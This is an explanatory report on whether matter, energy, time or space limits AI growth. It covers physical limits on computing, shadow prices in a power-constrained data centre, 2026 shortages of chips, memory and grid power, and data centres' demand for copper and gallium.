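# Which resource would limit the growth of artificial intelligence first: matter, energy, time or space

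## The four resources and what it means for one of them to be the limit

Training and running an AI system takes chips, buildings to house them, electricity and cooling. A shortage of any of these could hold back the growth of AI, and people who study that growth disagree about which shortage will come first. The possible limits fall under matter, energy, time and space. The cases they discuss range from the data centres of 2026 to imagined computers that would use all the light of a star.

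Growth meets a limit when the need for some input catches up with its supply, so which limit comes first depends on how fast AI grows and how far ahead one looks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if recent trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million AI chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. One can then check whether anybody could supply that many chips and that much power to one machine by 2030. If AI grows more slowly, both might be easy to supply. The horizon matters too, because a power station that takes five years to build can't help within two years but may supply enough power within ten.

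### Matter, energy, time and space

Matter means a stock of atoms in usable form, such as refined copper for cables, purified silicon for chips, and steel and concrete for the building. The usable form is important because atoms themselves are plentiful. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, a review of the obstacles to faster computers, Markov (2014) points out that silicon is the second most common element in Earth's crust, after oxygen, and that computing uses only a tiny fraction of Earth's mass. Silicon atoms will not run out, but there may still be shortages of metals that are rare or that only a few refineries produce.

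A computer needs a continuous flow of energy. It cannot run today on electricity that a power station will generate next year, and storage covers only part of a shortfall. A data centre can therefore run short of electricity even in a country with plenty of untapped coal and sunlight.

Time can limit growth in two ways. The first is latency, the delay before a step in a computation is complete. When steps must follow one another, adding machines does not shorten this delay. In training a large AI model, for example, data must pass forward and then backward through the model's layers before the next adjustment can begin. Epoch AI, a research group, calls the resulting speed limit the "latency wall" in its August 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The second is lead time, the wait between ordering a plant or a piece of equipment and using it. Epoch AI found only two American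 power stations above 3 gigawatts built since 2000. One of them, the West County Energy Center in Florida, received its construction permit in March 2006, and its third unit was finished by July 2011.

Space covers land, surface area and distance. A data centre needs land to stand on and surface area to shed heat, because nearly all of its electricity turns into heat. Packing equipment closely together makes that heat harder to remove. Markov recalls that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its high power density required awkward cooling. Distance matters because signals take time to travel. Light covers only about 6 centimetres in one cycle of a 5-gigahertz chip, and signals in the chip's wires are slower, so one cycle is now far too short for a signal to cross the whole chip.

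Distance strongly limits the speed of very large machines. Markov singles out a 1988 result by the computer scientist Fisher, who imagined an unlimited number of processors on a grid, each of finite size, exchanging signals at finite speed. If one processor needs T steps for a calculation, the number of steps the grid needs still grows as the cube root of T if the grid is flat, and as the fourth root if it is three-dimensional. Leaving constant factors aside, a job of a trillion steps cannot drop below about 10,000 steps on the flat grid or 1,000 on the three-dimensional one, however many processors are added. Markov regards this as one of the few reasonably tight limits in the subject.

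Time and space overlap. A delay can sensibly be counted under space if moving the parts closer together would shrink it, and under time if it would remain because the steps depend on one another.

A lack of training data or money could also slow AI down, but neither fits under the four headings. Epoch AI examined data alongside power, chips and latency. The scale-up it considered feasible would also need investors willing to commit hundreds of billions of dollars. A lack of money differs from a physical shortage because the chips and power may exist but go to another buyer.

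### Counting computation and energy

The amount of computation an AI system uses is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when Epoch AI made its forecast, performs about 1e15 (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model took about 4e25 FLOP, on 16,000 of these chips over 72 days.

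Energy is also measured both as an amount, in joules, and as a rate, in watts, with one watt equal to one joule per second. People often confuse the two. Epoch AI estimates that the Llama cluster needed 27 megawatts, as much power as 23,000 American households draw on average. Running it at that power for 72 days takes about 47 million kilowatt-hours, which is what about 4,700 households use in a year. Both comparisons are correct, but the first number of households is about five times larger because it compares power, while the second compares the energy used in 72 days with a household's use over a full year. Power usually matters more as a limit, because a grid has to deliver the watts while the chips are running.

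Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times, the time a quantity takes to double. Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in training grows about fourfold a year, which means it doubles every six months. A supply that grows by 15% a year doubles in about five years. Training computing would grow about a thousandfold in that time, so the supply could not keep up for long unless efficiency made up the difference.

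There is a limit to how efficient ordinary computers can become. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Here k is the Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2, about 0.69, appears because a bit has two possible states. At room temperature this minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure leaves the bit in the same state whether it held a 0 or a 1, but the information about its earlier value cannot disappear, so it passes into the surroundings as heat.

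Present machines use far more energy than the Landauer limit. An H100, with its share of servers and cooling, draws about 1,700 watts, or 1.7e-12 joules per FLOP, which is roughly 600 million times the limit for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because one FLOP involves erasing many bits. It also ignores speed, since the limit applies to infinitely slow erasure. Erasing a bit within a set time takes extra energy, and the shorter the time, the more it takes. *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (2021) extends this analysis to whole computers that must solve a problem of a given size by a deadline. It treats serial and parallel machines separately, because many slow processors can meet a deadline that a single processor could meet only by running faster.

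Energy may also limit speed more directly. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd derived a ceiling of 2E/πħ operations per second for a computer with energy E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant of quantum physics. A one-kilogram computer that could devote all its mass-energy to computation would reach about 5e50 operations per second. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) disputes the idea behind such bounds, concluding that energy limits speed only under a further assumption, such as a maximum number of quantum bits in a given volume. If that is right, the apparent energy limit is partly a limit of space. The dispute hardly matters for this decade's data centres. Markov calls bounds like Lloyd's too loose to obstruct practical computers, and they will become relevant only after engineers have dealt with the other obstacles.

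### A hall with more chips than power

Suppose a company has installed 100,000 H100 chips in one hall. Each chip draws 700 watts. Servers and networking equipment nearly double that, cooling and power distribution add another fifth, and Epoch AI rounds the total to 1.7 kilowatts per chip at peak. The hall therefore needs 170 megawatts, but the local utility can deliver only 150.

With 150 megawatts, about 88,000 chips can run. The other 12,000 sit idle, and at Epoch AI's figure of $30,000 per chip they are worth about $350 million. One more megawatt would let about 590 more chips run, while an additional chip would sit idle too. Power is therefore the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage sets the current level of output, so only more of it would raise output.

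The shadow price of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else held fixed. In the hall, the shadow price of a megawatt is about 590 running chips and the shadow price of a chip is zero. If the utility delivers 200 megawatts instead, all 100,000 chips run and 30 megawatts go unused, so the shadow price of a megawatt falls to zero and that of a chip rises to one running chip.

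| Power available | Chips running | One more megawatt adds | One more chip adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | about 88,000 | about 590 running chips | nothing |
| 170 MW | 100,000 | nothing | nothing |
| 200 MW | 100,000 | nothing | 1 running chip |

USMA's *Lesson 52* (2025), course notes from the US Military Academy, defines a constraint as binding when the two sides of its inequality are equal at the best solution, meaning nothing is left over. In the middle row, at 170 megawatts, power and chips are both binding, yet more of either one alone achieves nothing, so the company has to buy both to gain anything. A shadow price is thus valid only over a certain range, which in the first row ends after 20 megawatts.

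With more than one product, several inputs can be scarce at once. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) works through a problem that one can read as a small factory. Two products earn 3 and 5 per unit, and three capacities limit output. The best plan is to make 2 units of the first product and 6 of the second, which earns 36. One more unit of the first capacity would add nothing, because the plan doesn't use all of it. One more unit of the second would add 1.5, and one more of the third would add 1. These gains are the shadow prices. An AI company that splits its chips and power between training new models and serving existing ones is in the same position, so it may have two bottlenecks, and relieving one may raise earnings more than relieving the other.

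If a company subtracts its ordinary electricity bill when it calculates what a running chip earns, the shadow price of a megawatt is the most it should pay on top of the ordinary price for one more megawatt. Textbooks often present a shadow price as the most a buyer should pay in total, which *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns can lead to wrong decisions. Anyone who wants to infer scarcity from measured prices has to distinguish the premium from the total price.

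### Fixed proportions and substitutes

The hall follows a rule from farming. The German botanist Carl Sprengel stated it in 1840, and the chemist Justus von Liebig made it famous as the law of the minimum. The scarcest nutrient, relative to what the plant needs, determines how much the crop grows, and adding more of the plentiful nutrients does not increase the yield. Similarly, the number of chips running in the hall is the smaller of the number installed and the number the power supply can run, which is the available megawatts divided by the megawatts each chip needs.

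A teaching page from Stanford University applies the same law to the whole supply of AI computing. Its illustrative growth rates are 45% a year for chips, 35% for networks, 28% for memory bandwidth (the speed at which data reach the chip) and 15% for energy. The slowest-growing input sets the limit, so usable computing grows by 15% a year. If energy grew by 50% instead, memory bandwidth would become the limit, at 28%. The page describes itself as "a pedagogical toy", and one simplification it lists is treating the inputs as independent, although more chips need more energy.

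Another weakness is that the page compares growth rates, whereas Liebig's law is about amounts. The input that grows most slowly may not become the limit for years if it starts with a surplus. In the 200-megawatt hall, chips are the limit and 30 megawatts are spare. If the number of chips grows by 45% a year and the power supply by 15%, chips remain the limit for about eight months, until they need all the available power. Power then becomes the limit. If the two growth rates were swapped, power would never become the limit.

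Liebig's law also assumes that no input can substitute for another, which is a poor assumption for computers. Markov explains that the power a circuit uses for switching rises with its clock frequency and with the square of its voltage, and that slower chips can work at lower voltage. Many slow processors can therefore do the same work on less energy than a few fast ones, provided that dividing up the work adds little overhead. The company with 150 megawatts can run all 100,000 chips more slowly instead of leaving 12,000 switched off.

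As a rough calculation, suppose that voltage can fall in step with frequency, so that each chip's entire 1.7 kilowatts varies with the cube of its speed. Then 150 megawatts will run all the chips at 96% of full speed, which equals the output of 96,000 full-speed chips instead of 88,000. One more megawatt now adds the output of about 210 full-speed chips instead of 590. One more chip, which added nothing before, now adds about 0.64 of a full-speed chip's output, because spreading the same power over more chips raises efficiency. Both power and chips have a positive shadow price, so neither is the only limit. The real gain is smaller, because much of the 1.7 kilowatts goes to equipment whose power use does not follow the cube rule, and because voltage can fall only so far. Markov puts the minimum at about 200 millivolts, a fifth of the usual level when he wrote.

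Time can also replace other inputs. Meta could have done the Llama run with half the chips and half the megawatts if it had allowed 144 days instead of 72. Theory allows far more extreme exchanges. A reversible computer, which never erases anything, can in principle escape the Landauer limit, but it has to keep or undo its intermediate results, which takes memory and extra steps. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* proves that for certain strings of data the savings in heat can be exponential, given enough time. However, "enough" here means longer than any computable bound, so the proof has no practical use in engineering.

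Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another, and much of the disagreement about the limits of AI is about its value. A shortage of one input stops growth if the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, but mostly raises costs if other inputs can easily replace it.

### Which resource a shortage counts against

Companies run short of specific things, such as memory chips, electrical transformers or a connection to the grid, rather than "matter" or "time". To sort these shortages under the four resources, this report counts a shortage of a manufactured part as a shortage of the underlying input that nobody can increase within the horizon.

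Chips are the standard example. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the supply of AI chips was limited by two stages of manufacture, not by silicon. These were advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that sits beside the processor. Manufacturers can build more packaging lines and memory plants if they have orders and a few years, but mostly not within a year. The time needed to build factories is therefore usually the limit when chips are short.

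The same is often true of electricity. Epoch AI judged that a company willing to pay for new power stations could have much more power if it planned three to five years ahead. Until those stations are built, power is the binding constraint, but the underlying limit is time, because the fuel and sunlight to run them are already available. Energy is strictly the limit only when the flow of energy cannot grow, as for a machine that already captures all the light of its star.

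Under this rule, time is the answer to nearly every question about the near future, because almost any part takes a while to make. "Time" is therefore a poor answer unless we also say what we are waiting for. A five-year wait for a power station and a two-year wait for a packaging line are both shortages of time, but they require different orders, placed in different years. Over thirty years, neither wait is a limit, because somebody can build the stations and the factories well before then. The remaining limits are the things that more building cannot supply: the ore in the ground, the sunlight that falls on a planet, the area from which heat can escape, and the distance between one side of a machine and the other.

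## Chips and electricity for the data centres of 2026

In 2026, companies building AI data centres complain of shortages of both electricity and chips. A single data centre rarely lacks both at once, but among hundreds of them, some can easily lack electricity while others lack chips. People disagree about which shortage limits the industry's total capacity, and some of them sell a remedy for the one they blame.

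### How fast capacity and demand grow

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

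The capacity of the largest sites is growing faster than chip sales. To compare sites with different equipment, Epoch AI converts their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 by late May 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers 2019 to 2025, gives a doubling time of nine months for the leading machines.

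The record for electrical power at one site doubles only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Computing that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and power that doubles every ten months grows 2.3-fold, so computing per watt must be rising by about 43% a year. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of roughly 40% for the improvement in AI hardware. After the same correction for efficiency, the power needed by each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year, and builders and grids have to match that pace.

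Estimates of total power differ by what they include. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 gigawatts for all AI chips sold up to then, while Epoch AI estimates about 30 gigawatts for AI data centres at the end of 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from servers, networks and cooling, since processors use only about 40% of the power in such a data centre.

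Whether 2.5-fold growth is slow depends on demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) measures both the supply of computing and the demand for it in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. It estimates how many tokens a second Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran only Kimi K2.6, a large open model. These chips made up about 40% of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

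The calculation starts with one rack of 72 chips, whose users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Reading the input is mostly arithmetic, while writing the answer is mostly moving data, because the chips have to fetch the model from memory again for each token they write. With B users on the rack at once, a round of requests takes 1.5B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds of memory traffic. The rack can do both at the same time, so the longer of the two determines how long the round takes. Memory traffic is the limit up to about 870 users, so chips that calculated faster would not help until arithmetic becomes the limit above that number. When each user sends 25,000 tokens, as coding agents typically do, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users.

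Epoch AI then used 111 benchmark runs on real hardware to correct the estimate of the rack's output, which fell by more than a third, and scaled it up to all the racks sold. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for the short requests, 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens and 500 million for requests of 128,000. To estimate demand, Epoch AI assumed that the about 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it as heavily as Meta's employees do, or as some of Apple's engineers may. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so there is plenty of capacity for short requests but possibly far too little for the longest ones.

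Supply grows 3.4-fold a year by this method, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process grows about tenfold. The ratio of demand to supply therefore nearly triples each year, which would use up even a fivefold surplus in eighteen months. In a newer finding from November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, although raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If supply grew 4.6-fold a year, the same surplus would last two years.

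Demand is the less certain side of the comparison, because outsiders don't know how large the models behind those tokens are, and a small model needs far less computation per token than a large one. Still, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times, probably because it has little capacity to spare.

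One company can also grow faster than the whole industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of it in 2025, so their share can still rise. Epoch AI expects that rise to end within a few years, after which their growth will depend more directly on how much new capacity the world produces.

### From wafer to running server

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory prints many processors at once. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, prints the processors and packages them with high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The chips go into servers, which sit in racks in a data centre. The data centre needs either a grid connection or its own generators, as well as transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level the equipment can use.

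Each of these steps has its own wait. Epoch AI estimates the time from when a chipmaker uses each component to when the finished chip ships. It has also used satellite images, permits and company disclosures to track how long large sites take to reach 1 gigawatt. The turbine figure comes from a remark that Casey Handmer, who runs the solar-fuel company Terraform Industries, made to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, in *China is killing the US on energy*. The grid figures come from Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

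| Step | Wait |
|---|---|
| Processor wafer | about 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| High-bandwidth memory | at least 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Packaging | about 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Building | 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt |
| Gas turbine | until about 2030 for an order placed in 2025 |
| Grid connection for a power plant | a median of 55 months in 2023, up from under 20 in 2005 |

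The waits for wafers, memory and packaging are short because they cover only production time in existing factories. When those factories are full, a buyer has to wait for a new production line, which takes far longer than 16 weeks.

The main bottleneck in AI chip production has shifted over the past two years. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging lines, which handled 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

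As the packaging shortage eased, memory became scarce. Newer chips carry much more memory: Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. In the second half of 2025, the same four companies consumed nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, after American export controls had shut Chinese buyers out of the market. Epoch AI finds that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% to 63% in two years. All three makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage will probably last through 2027. The growth of coding agents is making the shortage worse, because long requests need the most memory.

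Processor wafers have been easier to get. AI chips used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, and the rest went into phones, personal computers and other products. A company that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker without waiting for a new factory. Getting more this way will become harder as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI uses a larger share of its capacity.

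The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At the 2023 median, a new power plant that joined the grid connection queue when construction began would still have more than two years to wait when the data centre opened. Much of the debate about power concerns what a company can do during that wait.

### The case that power binds

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It focuses on what it calls speed-to-power, or how soon a site can get its electricity.

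Works in Progress, a magazine, argues that America has enough electricity and that the difficulty is connecting to the grid. Before a power plant or data centre connects, the grid operator simulates the hours of highest demand to find which parts of the network the new connection would overload and what strengthening them would cost. The applicant then agrees to go ahead or withdraws. A withdrawal can invalidate the calculations for later applicants, which assumed that the upgrades would be built, and the operator may have to redo them. Operators mostly handle requests in order of arrival and charge little for them, so developers apply early and sometimes in several places for the same project.

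In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were asking to join the main Texas grid. The grid's record demand was 85.9 gigawatts, and the combined demand of all the world's AI data centres was about 30. Many of these projects will never be built. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000. If the Texas data centres drop out at the same rate, about 40 gigawatts would remain, nearly half the grid's record demand. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. In 2025, PJM, the largest American grid, failed to buy as much future generating capacity as it expects to need.

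Business Insider reported on 21 October 2026 that Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion worth a month after that, and that some were waiting in warehouses because the data centres lacked the power to run them. People now call such chips "dark GPUs", as Singh (2026) explains in *What are dark GPUs* (a GPU is the kind of processor Nvidia sells for AI). Amazon replied that keeping finished hardware close to where it will go is "best business practice". IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* rightly notes that the report does not show that all the incoming racks are idle.

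Other projects are running late before any chips arrive. After state regulators blocked the gas pipeline that was to supply its Project Jupiter in New Mexico, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting a contract. The Week's *Data centers*, a press review that recounts this case, also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-centre capacity may materialise in the near term. Power would not be the only cause, since the review also lists worker shortages, slow permits and local opposition.

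Industry statements support the same conclusion, but they deserve less weight because the companies making them have a commercial interest in it. At a press event held by Vertiv, Nvidia's Rod Evans said that a customer who signs a contract for 100 megawatts will get 93 "with a bit of luck". TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* concluded from the event that the grid connection has replaced chips as the main bottleneck. Vertiv sells power equipment for data centres. Nvidia sells chips that do more work per watt than their predecessors, which appeal most to customers who can't get more power. Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, reports that SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for existing buildings on the grounds that new data centres take too long. These companies' claims may well be true, but the internal emails behind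 the Amazon story are better evidence because they weren't written to win customers.

### The case that chips and memory bind

Handmer believes that chips are the key bottleneck. Electricity makes up about 10% of the cost of running a model for customers, so if its price tripled, the total cost would rise by only a fifth. A company can therefore afford to buy expensive power instead of waiting for cheap power. When xAI's Memphis site opened in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply it with only 8 megawatts, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site and started without waiting for more grid power.

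This cannot go on indefinitely if turbine makers have sold their output until 2030. In early 2025, Mother Jones reported a longer backlog, of roughly a decade, at the turbine maker GE Vernova. Handmer expects solar panels and batteries to take over, because dozens of manufacturers compete to make the panels and a data centre with its own panels doesn't need the grid. He has an interest here too, since his company plans to turn solar electricity into fuel.

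The existing grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because it is built to meet a few hours of peak demand. In Texas, 42% of capacity was unused for half of the time in 2024, according to Works in Progress. A Duke University study found that cutting power use by 0.5% over a year could free enough supply for nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand (Mother Jones, 2025). For a data centre, a 0.5% cut equals 44 hours a year switched off. That is a small sacrifice for being connected several years earlier, provided that the data centre's operator accepts the arrangement and the cuts coincide with peak demand. Epoch AI's staff likewise argued in December 2025 that American power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

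A company can install generators at a data centre that lacks power, but it has no comparable way around a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which it cannot make on site. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the lithography machines that print the circuits. TSMC announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Companies would have little reason to finance a supplier's factory if they expected to lack the electricity to run their chips.

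Handmer's 10% shows that companies would pay a great deal for more power, but that is equally true when power is the binding constraint. An input can be a small part of the bill and still limit growth if nothing can replace it. In the hall with 100,000 H100s, every missing megawatt leaves about $18 million worth of chips idle, however cheap the electricity is. The argument also requires that money brings power sooner, and the turbines in Memphis are much better evidence for that than the electricity bill.

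### Chips shipped and gigawatts switched on

Epoch AI derives the nine-month doubling from chips sold, whether or not they are running, so that figure cannot settle the dispute. Data centre sites are a better test. Before 2026 began, Epoch AI listed five that would probably pass 1 gigawatt of total power during the year, including xAI's Colossus 2, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic.

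Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824 in November 2026. These figures cover only the computing equipment. Cooling and losses usually add 20 to 40%, so each site has probably passed one gigawatt, although any single estimate could easily be off by a factor of 1.4. The largest projects are therefore getting their power roughly when they need it. But they have the richest owners and can outbid others for turbines, so smaller projects may be doing worse.

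If a GB300 rack costs about $4 million, Amazon's August delivery came to 1,250 racks, or 90,000 chips. Each rack draws up to 142 kilowatts, so together they would need up to about 180 megawatts, less than a fifth of New Carlisle's capacity. Amazon and Nvidia plan to install two million more chips in Amazon's data centres over 2027 and 2028, or about 83,000 a month. Even if every rack from August stayed in storage, the stockpile would equal only about one month of those installations. If the later deliveries of $3 billion a month also stayed in warehouses, the problem would soon be much more serious.

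A stockpile can also be a sign that chips are scarce. A company that could buy racks at any time would order them for the day the power came on. Amazon may be taking them early because, as IBTimes UK suggests, waiting could mean missing a delivery window. An extra rack adds no computing capacity at a site without power, but Amazon buys it because it expects to have power later and fears that it won't be able to get chips then.

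Meanwhile, chip shipments keep rising. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google-designed TPU chips, with the combined computing capacity of 2 million H100s, twice the capacity it shipped in the previous quarter. The Colossus 2 data centre needs 946 megawatts for a planned 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If TPUs need as much power per H100-equivalent, Broadcom's shipments from that quarter alone would need about 1.7 gigawatts, more than any AI site in the world can now draw.

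Known building plans imply slower growth than in the recent past. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Going from 1,037 to 2,263 megawatts in about a year and a half means doubling every sixteen months, while the record has so far doubled every ten months. Faster projects may still appear, since some builders can build a gigawatt site from bare ground in about a year.

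On this evidence, memory probably limited the world's total AI computing more than power did in 2025 and 2026, while power and construction determined where the chips ran and how soon. Power and construction could become the larger limit in 2027 if memory makers expand and half of the planned sites are late. Both conclusions are uncertain because there is no public count of idle chips. Asa Fitch of The Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Week, suspects that even the chipmakers can't tell how much data-centre capacity is under construction.

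### What the companies are waiting for

Both shortages count mainly as shortages of time under the sorting rule, because companies lack finished factories, turbines and power lines, all of which can be built. A lack of money does not seem to be causing the delay. Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion in August 2026 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Part of the wait for a grid connection comes from the rules for handling requests, whereas only a new production line can end a memory shortage. Works in Progress proposes that grid operators auction places in a faster queue, so that speculative projects fall behind. Texas already lets power plants connect before network upgrades are complete if they agree to switch off when the lines are overloaded. Such changes could save months or years without new equipment.

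Refusals fit the rule less well. If regulators keep a pipeline out of New Mexico, Oracle cannot get the gas by waiting and will need another source of power or another site. That is closer to a shortage of space, meaning places where a company may build. Vertiv's Paul Ryan said at the same press event that some places offer power or a permit but not both, and that some offering both are so remote that the equipment can barely get there.

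A company can get hardly any more memory by the end of 2027 than it has already reserved, and it can get more power only from sources that bypass the usual queue. If it orders memory, turbines and a grid connection now, all of them should arrive by 2032, provided that waits are no longer than they were in 2025 and 2026.

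## The raw materials in a data centre

Money for new memory plants, turbines, power lines and data centres is of little use if miners and refiners cannot supply the materials to build them. The example here is a 1-gigawatt data centre, about the size that the largest sites reached in 2026.

The World Economic Forum estimates that data centres hold 60 to 70 tonnes of minerals per megawatt, as cited by Reuters columnist Andy Home in *Column: AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*. A gigawatt would therefore need 60,000 to 70,000 tonnes. Copper makes up about half of this total, so the estimate probably leaves out the building's steel and concrete.

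| Material | Amount in 1 gigawatt | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete and steel | most of the mass | foundations, floors, frame |
| Copper | about 30,000 tonnes | power cables, connectors, heat exchangers |
| Aluminium | probably tens of thousands of tonnes | cooling systems, racks |
| Silicon | small | chips |
| Gallium | roughly 7 tonnes | power electronics, lasers for optical links |
| Germanium | small | glass of optical fibres |
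| Rare earths | small | magnets in disc drives and fans |
| Tantalum | small | capacitors, lining of the wires inside chips |
| Gold | small | electrical contacts |
| Helium and high-purity quartz | almost none | cooling wafers and holding molten silicon in factories |

Cooling uses about 55% of the aluminium in a data centre, and racks and enclosures use another 25%, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The figures for copper and gallium come from the two calculations below.

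### A year's copper and a year's gallium

Estimates of the copper used per megawatt of data centre capacity differ widely. Home cites 47 tonnes for an AI training centre in China and 30 to 40 for data centres in general, excluding those that mine cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout pushes copper toward shortages analysts warn* gives 27 to 33. The lower figure may come from a single building, since Fastmarkets, which reports metal prices, gives 27 tonnes for a data centre that Microsoft built in Chicago in 2009. S&P Global (2024) reported that the bank Macquarie expected only 4.2 tonnes because optical fibre is replacing copper for carrying data.

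S&P Global's *Substantial Shortfall in Copper Supply Widens* (2026) projects that the world's data centres will reach about 550 gigawatts by 2040, more than five times the 2022 level. That is an increase of roughly 440 gigawatts over 18 years, or about 25 gigawatts a year. AI data centres alone may already be growing at this pace. If their 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 came from additions that grew 1.8-fold each year, the 2026 addition would be about 24 gigawatts.

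At 30 tonnes per megawatt, 25 gigawatts of new data centres would need 750,000 tonnes of copper. The world's mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2025, according to the *Copper* chapter of the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (Flanagan, 2026), so the data centres would take about 3.3% of a year's output. The share would be 5.1% at 47 tonnes per megawatt and less than 0.5% at Macquarie's figure.

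This sum leaves out the grid. Press Portal's *Report Finds Grid Upgrades Drive Three to Four Times More Aluminium* (2026), a Wood Mackenzie release, puts copper and aluminium demand from grid upgrades at three to four times server-only estimates. Even four times 750,000 tonnes would be 13% of mine output.

If the capacity that data centres add each year kept growing 1.8-fold annually, electricity would very probably run short before copper. After about six years, the additions would require all the copper now mined each year, but they would also total some 770 gigawatts a year, nine times the record demand on the main Texas grid.

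*Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres could account for 2% of copper demand and more than a tenth of gallium demand in 2030. Demand for gallium was about 1,000 tonnes in 2025 and should grow by 12% a year, according to S&P figures in Kitco's *Niche metals test West’s resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026). At that rate, demand would reach about 1,760 tonnes in 2030, and data centres would need at least 176 tonnes of it. Spread over 25 gigawatts, this is about 7 kilograms per megawatt, compared with 30,000 kilograms of copper.

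The world produced 900 tonnes of new gallium in 2025 (Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*), and data centres would need about a fifth of that amount. But China produced 99% of the total, and all other countries together produced only 9 tonnes. Even if only half of the new data centres were built outside China, they would need about ten times as much gallium as the rest of the world now produces.

Data centres can get the copper they need by taking a little from many other users, because the copper industry is so large and widespread. Gallium can be impossible to get even in much smaller quantities, because one country makes nearly all of it.

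### Ore in the ground

Geologists distinguish between reserves, the deposits that can be mined at a profit today, and resources, which include all known or inferred deposits that might be mined some day. Flanagan puts the world's copper reserves at 980 million tonnes, or 43 years of mining at the present rate. Reserves grow when exploration finds new deposits or a higher price makes poorer ones worth mining, so this figure does not predict when copper will run out. Identified resources come to 1.5 billion tonnes, and geologists expect undiscovered deposits to hold another 3.5 billion.

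Estimates of reserves also depend on the reporting standard. Flanagan puts Australia's copper reserves at 100 million tonnes, but only 27 million tonnes meet the Australian mining industry's reporting code or an equivalent standard.

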